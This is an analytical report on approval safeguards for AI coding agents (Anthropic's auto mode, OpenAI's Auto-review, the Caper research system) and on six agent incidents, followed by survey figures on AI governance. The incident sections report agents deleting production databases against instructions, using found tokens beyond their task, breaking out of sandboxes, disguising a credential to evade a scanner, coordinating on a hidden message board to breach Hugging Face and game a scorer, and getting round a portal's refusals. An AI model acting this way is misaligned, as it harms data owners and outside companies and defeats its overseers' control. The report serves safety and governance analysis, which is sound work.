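Anthropic illustrates the design with cases adapted from its own incident log. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, but the agent listed those on the shared server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, a proposed action goes through up to five steps:

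1. Claude Code checks its permission rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as a text search, run at once, and so do commands the user has already chosen to allow. This saves time and money, but the classifier never reviews anything on the list. Claude Code therefore sets aside rules broad enough to permit any code, such as a rule that allows all Python programs. Anthropic accepts that it will not catch every such rule.

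2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, which keeps ordinary coding fast. The safeguard is version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. It helps only if the team has saved its work there and someone reads the changes later.

3. Everything else, including the command to delete the branches, goes to a fast filter. A language model (Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026) answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. The filter is cheap and misses little, but it stops many harmless actions.

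4. If the filter flags an action, the same model considers it again and reasons before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the earlier computation. This check rescues most of the harmless actions but also releases some dangerous ones.

5. If the second check blocks the action too, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A mistaken block then usually costs one retry instead of halting a long job. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the person.

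The second check should block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. The model's instructions include more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or weakening security. They also require the model to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user authorises it.

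The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and text planted in a file or web page doesn't reach it. When Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

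The drawback of this design is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the invoice agent used this design, the classifier would receive the clerk's request to pay this week's invoices and a proposed payment of €4,200 to some account, but nothing showing whether the account number came from the supplier database or a forged email. A program that compares the account number with the database would be a better check on that payment.

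Planted text can still reach the agent itself, so a separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier also checks the assignment, because in the second agent's session it would look like a request from the user. The classifier checks again when the work comes back, but can then only add a warning.

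### The March error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. The fast filter alone would stop about 9 dangerous calls and 849 harmless ones. With both checks, auto mode blocks about 8 dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones, and lets 2 dangerous calls through. Only about one in six blocked calls is dangerous, even though the false-positive rate is below half a percent. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, only about one in 50 blocked calls would be.

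The number of blocks is a poor measure of a classifier's value because it includes blocks of harmless calls. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about three customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

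False alarms alone should rarely return control to the person. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before reaching 20 false blocks, though it could get there sooner if it keeps retrying similar calls.

The 17% figure is much less certain than the other two because it comes from 9 misses in only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which would let through between one and three of the ten dangerous calls in the example above. The fast filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but repeating the same cases does not add new ones. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those might also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

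In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change. The request did not mention a force-push, which overwrites history on the shared server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

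### From option to default

*Anthropic What's New — Week 13*, a digest of release notes, lists auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23 March 2026. Users had to select it, and Anthropic aimed it mainly at people who would otherwise skip all permission checks.

Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team customers for the classifier's extra computation when it made auto mode their default in August. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud platform still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although its published safety data covered only Claude Code.

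Soldani, who checked Anthropic's documentation on 12 November, reports that from release 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan. Exceptions include sessions that a program starts with nobody present, which begin in manual mode and refuse any call that needs approval. Organisations can disable auto mode, and a project's own settings files can't turn it on.

In March, Anthropic argued that auto mode was much safer than having no checks. By August, it was arguing that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, which is a stronger claim and needs different evidence.

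### The evidence Anthropic offered

Besides the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic reported outside attacks on the classifier, an analysis of real sessions and a comparison with a competitor.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three methods: inserting failures of varying severity into records of real agent sessions, running existing benchmarks for monitors, and attacking the classifier dynamically. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic never had access to.

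Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks had been used by Anthropic to improve the classifier, so the result may be too favourable. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks also started at 12%, it would have ended near 8%. So the improvement was probably real, but the attacks were artificial, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

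Anthropic itself analysed the real sessions, which were from May and June 2026 and had been flagged by its safety systems. It used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

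The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but it may not be due to the classifier. Users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work, which could exaggerate the classifier's benefit. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure, where serious harm is most likely. But if auto mode sessions are longer, they give the agent more chances to do harm, and the comparison would understate the benefit. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often serious harm occurs across all sessions.

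Anthropic commissioned the third test from Trajectory Labs. It compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, and 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode, which has no such review.

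This result is mostly evidence about the models, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had far more to stop and reduced the success rate by about 69%.

Repeating each scenario also makes the zero look more certain than it is. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 runs are independent, but about 4% if only the 72 scenarios are. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection in both products and did not test the safeguards built into the companies' own browser connections. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

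### OpenAI's account of Auto-review

In Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have gone to a person.

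In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injection cases involving three kinds of attack. Across all kinds of attack, it refused 90.2% of prompt injection cases, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the cases it allowed weren't serious. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users at OpenAI had approved. That would imply a false-positive rate of 0.9% if the users were always right, but some may have approved requests they should have refused.

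Trajectory Labs' results suggest that Auto-review let through about 31% of the attackers' actions (5.83 ÷ 19.03), assuming GPT-5.6 Sol proposed them equally often in both Codex modes. OpenAI's tests suggest a figure between 1% and 10%. Both could be accurate, because the attacks differed and the reviewer doesn't receive every action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, calls to connected tools go to the reviewer only if the tool's labels or settings require approval. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the successful attacks reached the reviewer.

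The Codex reviewer also receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. It gets tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look things up without changing anything. This makes it better able to trace where an account number came from, but planted text can reach it too. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving some commands, and warn against treating it as a security guarantee or as protection from a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

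### Judging what a command does

Auto mode and Auto-review both decide before the command runs, so they face the same problem as a person asked to approve `cargo build`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar command, `make clean && make`, which in one project deletes only files that the agent can recreate and in another deletes the source code and its history.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs the agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, disconnects the network and records what the command changes, reads and tries to send. It then gives a language model the user's task and a short report of these effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

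Caper was tested on SABER, a benchmark in which a reasonable request can lead a coding agent to leak, delete or weaken something. Caper had harmful outcomes in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems and 19.7% with no approval. Of the six, Auto mode had the lowest rate and YoloFS, which can't undo a leak, had the highest.

Wu and colleagues built a second benchmark from 102 dangerous tasks, in which the harm comes from code that the command runs. Each task is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command.

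| | SABER: harmful outcomes | SABER: completed safely | Second benchmark: harmful outcomes | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | |
| Auto mode with a substitute classifier model | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own scaffold | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, instead of Anthropic's models, so the auto mode figures don't describe the product that Anthropic's customers use. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, where both systems used those models inside Claude Code. In those rows, Caper's advantage on SABER was 4.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. On the second benchmark the gap is too large to be chance, though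 Wu and colleagues designed that benchmark around the weakness Caper addresses. They also corrected SABER's grader before comparing the systems, but Caper had the lowest rate under the original grader too.

Only seeing the command's actual effects, not more reasoning about the command, reduced both harm and the blocking of harmless twins. When the same model judged the full conversation without a report of effects, it blocked 61.8% of the twins. With predicted effects, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with observed effects, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

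Caper is practical for commands whose effects stay inside the sandbox. It adds about half a second to an allowed command, on top of a median of 3.2 seconds for the model's decision. But a company can't test a bank payment by running it, because restoring a snapshot doesn't undo the payment. Caper also covers only shell commands, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to it.

### Blocks for the wrong reason

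A classifier can also block a dangerous action without recognising that it was unauthorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated reviewers follow authorisation by keeping the operation the same and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is legitimate while a manager's delegation is active but forbidden after the manager withdraws it. The study did not test auto mode or Auto-review.

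In one run, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to explain its decisions in a set format. It approved none of 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them were blocked automatically only because it failed to produce a usable answer. It also approved only 10 of 80 permitted operations. When Jing and colleagues forced its output into the correct format, it approved 71 of the permitted operations and still none of the forbidden ones. A buyer who counted only blocked attacks would have given both versions a perfect score.

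Adding a second reviewer removed at most one wrong approval and blocked many permitted requests. On 1,215 requests with formal access rules, the larger Qwen3.5-27B alone approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests and 757 of 767 permitted ones. Also requiring approval from an OpenAI safety model removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 of those 757 permitted requests. Using Qwen3.5-9B as the second reviewer instead left the wrong approval in place and blocked 109 of the 757. A company adding a reviewer therefore needs to count the permitted requests it blocks as well as the wrong approvals it removes.

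### When one model checks another

The model checking an agent may make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic used a Claude model to check Claude agents, and OpenAI describes its reviewer as another Codex agent. If two models learned from similar data, both may misread the same vague request. Withholding the agent's explanations keeps those explanations from influencing the classifier, but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that both models share.

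The published results don't settle how serious the problem of errors shared by the agent and the classifier is. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions, which a Claude agent had proposed, and only 5.7% of the artificial leaks. Shared errors could explain the difference, but so could the greater difficulty of judging consent. The two Qwen models made the same wrong approval, but the smaller one approved 58% of all forbidden requests, so a single overlap could easily be chance. Choosing a classifier from another supplier doesn't help when the command's text doesn't reveal the harm. In Wu and colleagues' tests, auto mode allowed considerable harm for this reason, even though the agent and the classifier came from different developers.

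For routine commands, the case for replacing the person with a classifier is strong, because the person often approves nearly everything or has turned the prompts off. A company can also rerun the same test cases whenever the classifier changes, which is hard to do with a human reviewer. However, a classifier does not remove any of the agent's rights, and in Sharma and colleagues' tests, auto mode left more unneeded privilege than the other four defences.

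The case for classifier approval is much weaker for rare and irreversible actions. Even some of the satisfied customers Vorwerck cites make exceptions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Accountability is harder to arrange when a classifier allows a payment than when a clerk releases it, because the company knows the clerk decided and can ask why. The developer wrote the classifier's default rules, an administrator accepted them and the clerk made a vague request, but none of them considered that payment. A clerk who approves everything unread hasn't considered it either, which is a fair criticism of careless approval, but the supplier whose payment went astray still has no one to hold responsible if a classifier allowed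 it.

A company can assign part of the responsibility in advance, for example by naming one person to decide which actions the classifier may approve, read a sample of what it allowed, and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model. For the invoice agent, that person might let a classifier review mailbox searches and payment drafts, and keep the existing approval gates for everything else. Claude Code's users also remain accountable for what they delegate. As the Gusto engineer told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

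## Incidents and the controls that were missing

Six incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 suggest which controls were missing when agents took unwanted actions. Three involved coding agents at companies that had deployed them. The other three happened at OpenAI while it was using or testing its own models, most of them unreleased.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that he repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), he had also told it to show him every proposed change first. The agent deleted the live database despite these instructions.

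The agent could delete production data because it had rights over that data, even though it was meant for development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute this. He called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". Lemkin was best placed to stop it, but his freeze and his request to see changes were only instructions to the model. The software did not make the agent wait for his approval.

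The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). A deployer that relied on the agent's answer might have given up on data it could still restore.

Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a planning-only mode, and better rollback. The separation would have prevented this deletion whatever the model proposed. The planning-only mode turns Lemkin's freeze into a limit on autonomy that software can enforce. Better rollback reduces the harm from destructive actions that the other two controls fail to stop.

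### PocketOS and a forgotten token

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that its credentials did not match. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, instead of stopping to ask, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its recent backups. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes Crane as saying that a single call deleted both the database and the backups.

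The PocketOS incident is almost the same as Anthropic's example of an overeager agent that went looking for other tokens after an authentication error. At PocketOS, the token worked, and the company had not realised how much it allowed, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene, so only a decision made before the call could have stopped it. An approval gate on deletions would have given Crane a chance to reject the call, but Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that it ran without a confirmation step. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion even without a gate, and backups under a separate account would have limited the loss.

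Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed systemic failures at two vendors in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His own company, PocketOS, had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, though a customer can't easily restrict a token without knowing what it permits. PocketOS eventually got its data back. Particle.news reports that Railway introduced a delay before deletions take effect, so the same action can now be reversed during that period.

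Some of the detail comes from the agent's written "confession", so The Verge advises caution about it. The provider's log of the call is better evidence, because a model explaining its action afterwards generates a plausible explanation, which may not match what caused the action.

### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that a change made by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, caused the outage. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never released its internal report. These sources claimed that engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervening and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*.

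Amazon rejects this account and attributes the disruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

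The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false, but The Decoder quotes an earlier response that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

A role with narrower permissions was the missing control in the December outage, whether the cause was the agent's choice to delete the environment or the misconfigured role. The dispute over the cause therefore matters less to a deployer than it seems. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have made the same change, but that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to. An agent that selects its own solution creates more opportunities for a permissions mistake to cause damage.

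It is less clear whether an approval gate was missing. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, Amazon's spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default. Either someone had changed that setting or an engineer approved the action, but it is unclear from Amazon's statement which happened. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A second person must now approve the access, but need not approve each action taken with it.

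### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to it and monitored their use. The model then behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed.

In one case, a model was asked to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps for a public benchmark. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked that submission, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

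The harm was small because the result was a useful training method, but OpenAI could not take the result back. Although staff closed the submission quickly, other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scanner blocked its credential, the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It disclosed this in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. An approval gate that reviews one action at a time can miss such a sequence, whether the reviewer is a person or a classifier.

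OpenAI's staff stopped the model by withdrawing access after they had seen several such incidents. Stopping it sooner would have required a monitor that followed the whole session, and an hour would have been long enough for the monitor to act. The company has now added one, which can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It also built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, which its models had been doing poorly.

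OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. It reported, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one of the misses, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command did no damage only because it happened to time out before taking effect. OpenAI restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

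### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it discovered that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents exploited flaws in the service to leave one another messages and to get online. Some then searched other companies' systems for help with their tasks.

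*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

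The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Several people had a chance to stop this, but each had only part of the information. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down the package service, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Those leading the response did not know how significant the message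 board was. Evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

OpenAI had people who could halt the evaluation, but no clear rule about when they had to. Under a rule it has since introduced, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved made the incident worse. They were 198 of the 898 tasks, but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents most involved had also used a very large amount of reasoning. Either of two limits on autonomy would probably have ended many of these runs before they reached anyone else's servers: a cap on effort, or credit for reporting that a task seemed impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken.

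As in AISI's runs the same month, the developer's usual safeguards were off. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the production ChatGPT scaffold and instructions. It also reports that Auto-review would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These are the responsible company's own claims about what would have happened, and its researchers had used hindsight from the investigation to make monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

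The outside investigators could not check those claims. According to METR's account, republished by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

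### The Medicare statistics portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found an earlier case. Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an agent in an internal evaluation had to research public spending in Victoria, Australia, on medicines for skin diseases. The agent had internet access, which the task required, but according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

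After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and the government called the impact relatively minor. A report by the news agency EFE, carried by Infobae, lists credentials among the things the agent consulted, but OpenAI wrote to the portal's operator that it had found no evidence of this.

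The agent was not stopped because nobody noticed it. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not notify the operator, Services Australia, until 10 September. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

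A sandbox that blocked the internet would have prevented the breach but also the research. A search tool that could only fetch public pages would have been a better restriction, although such a tool can still have gaps. OpenAI could also have had a program pause the agent after a website repeatedly refused its requests, since that is a sign that the agent should ask someone. The company has now added something similar. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI monitors training and tests in real time, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this allowed OpenAI to report a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

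Part of the responsibility lies with the portal, an old system with a flaw that let outsiders run commands on it. But a deployer can't assume every website its agent visits is secure, and the owners of those websites did not agree to take part in the deployer's tests.

### Incidents and controls compared

The table shows whether each of four controls was in place in the six incidents. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts, and "not reported" means that those accounts do not show whether the control was in place.

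| Incident | Evaluation | Autonomy limit | Privilege separation | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Not reported | A code freeze, but only as an instruction | Missing: a development agent could change production data | Missing: the agent could act without showing the change |
| PocketOS | Not reported | Nothing enforced a stop when the credentials failed | Missing: one token could delete the data and the backups | Missing: the deletion needed no confirmation |
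| Amazon's Kiro | Not reported | Disputed: unnamed sources claim that nobody intervened | Missing: the role was broader than intended | On by default, according to Amazon; its use here is unclear |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Done, but missed the behaviour | An instruction to post only to Slack, with no enforced stop | Present, but the model found a weakness | Checks on single actions missed the overall aim |
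| Hugging Face | The agents were in an evaluation when it happened | No effective stop for tasks that seemed impossible | Present, but the shared package service had flaws | Auto-review was not running |
| Medicare portal | The agent was in an evaluation when it happened | No effective stop after repeated refusals | Too weak: internet access went beyond reading public pages | Not reported |

The three deployers most clearly lacked privilege separation. Each agent had, or could get, access that its task did not need, and removing that access would have prevented the harm without any improvement to the model. Even Amazon's own account of its incident supports this.

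Two of OpenAI's three incidents, by contrast, began when agents got past an existing boundary, and they had hours or weeks to do it. More separation would have helped, and OpenAI is adding it, but these cases also support monitoring the whole run and having a rule for when to stop it. They involved unusually capable and persistent models, in two cases with safeguards turned off. Deployers therefore shouldn't assume that an ordinary office agent will search for flaws in its sandbox, but they shouldn't rule it out, because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

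The evaluation column is the hardest to interpret because nobody can know what a test that was never run would have found, whereas an overly powerful token is easy to identify after an incident. A long enough test with a broken credential might have exposed the behaviour at PocketOS. OpenAI tested its long-running model but missed the problem because its tests were shorter than the model's actual work.

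### Why the table can't rank the controls

Each of the six incidents became public because someone had a reason to publish it, so they are not a representative sample. Crane's post about PocketOS received 6.5 million views, according to Notebookcheck; the Kiro story came from unnamed insiders; and OpenAI disclosed its own incidents, one of them nearly three months late. A small firm that loses a database and restores it from a backup the same afternoon has little reason to tell anyone.

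Successful controls leave even less of a public record. If an agent tries to delete a database and its token lacks the right to do so, the agent gets an error message and no newspaper reports it. OpenAI's account of seven requests that its Auto-review refused is one of the few exceptions. Counting incidents can therefore make a good control look bad. If 5 of 1,000 companies with approval gates had an incident, and 4 of 100 companies without gates did, the press would report more incidents at companies with gates, although their rate would be 0.5% and the others' 4%.

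Many incidents probably remain undiscovered. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and Information Age reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Few deployers keep the records needed for such a review, and fewer could afford one. A developer that searches thoroughly will also find more incidents, and so appear more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

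Incident databases repeat the errors in the reports they collect. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry written partly by AI, classifies the Replit deletion as permanent data loss, but Lemkin had recovered the data. Anyone using that database to count severe incidents would count this one wrongly.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI has said it would welcome. Both measures would produce a fuller list of failures, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many agents organisations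 have deployed and under which controls.

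## What surveys say about organisations without AI governance

Most figures on how many organisations use AI agents, and how many have rules for them, come from surveys. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) is often quoted as finding that 63% of organisations have no AI governance policy and 97% lack proper access controls for AI, but neither figure is a share of organisations in general.

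### The 63% and the 97%

For the 2025 report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations. IBM sponsored the study, analysed the answers and published them. All 600 had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025, so the results describe only breached organisations.

The 63% combines the 41% of organisations that had no AI governance policy and the 22% that were still developing one. IBM describes these as policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, which is AI that staff use without their employer's approval. A company with rules about chatbots could therefore count as having a policy even if it had no rules for agents.

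The 97% applies only to the 13% of the 600 organisations, or about 78, that reported a security incident involving an AI model or application that led to a breach. About 76 of them lacked proper AI access controls. The report gives no figure for the other organisations, so the 97% doesn't show how common such controls were among all 600. In its press release, IBM (2025) dropped the word "proper" and made the stronger claim that 97% of the compromised organisations had no AI access controls in place.

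Organisations with a finished policy often lacked controls to go with it. Of the 37% that had a policy, 45% had a strict approval process for AI deployments, 34% regularly checked for unapproved AI and 22% did adversarial testing. Those groups made up about 17%, 13% and 8% of all 600 organisations. The figures exclude any organisations that approved or tested their AI without a finished policy.

The report also claims that 87% of organisations had no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. This can't be a share of the same 600 organisations, because 37% of them had a policy. The figure may be a labelling error, since 87% is also the share that did not report an AI incident. Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* repeated the 87% alongside the 63%. It also said that 34,652 people were interviewed, which is the total for 20 years of these studies.

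### The 2026 edition

The next edition (IBM, 2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The share without a finished AI governance policy rose from 63% to 68%. *Policy without control* (2026), an article in the legal technology trade publication ComplexDiscovery, splits that figure into two groups. The share with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still developing one rose from 22% to 33%. The overall increase therefore came from organisations that were still developing a policy.

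Neither headline would show that organisations had changed, because Ponemon recruits a different sample each year. Ponemon also doesn't choose organisations at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the five-point rise.

In 2026, 21% of organisations reported an AI-related breach, up from 13%, and 92% of those (about 116 of 126) lacked proper access controls. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, applies both the 92% and the 68% to organisations that had an AI-related incident, but the 68% refers to all 602 organisations.

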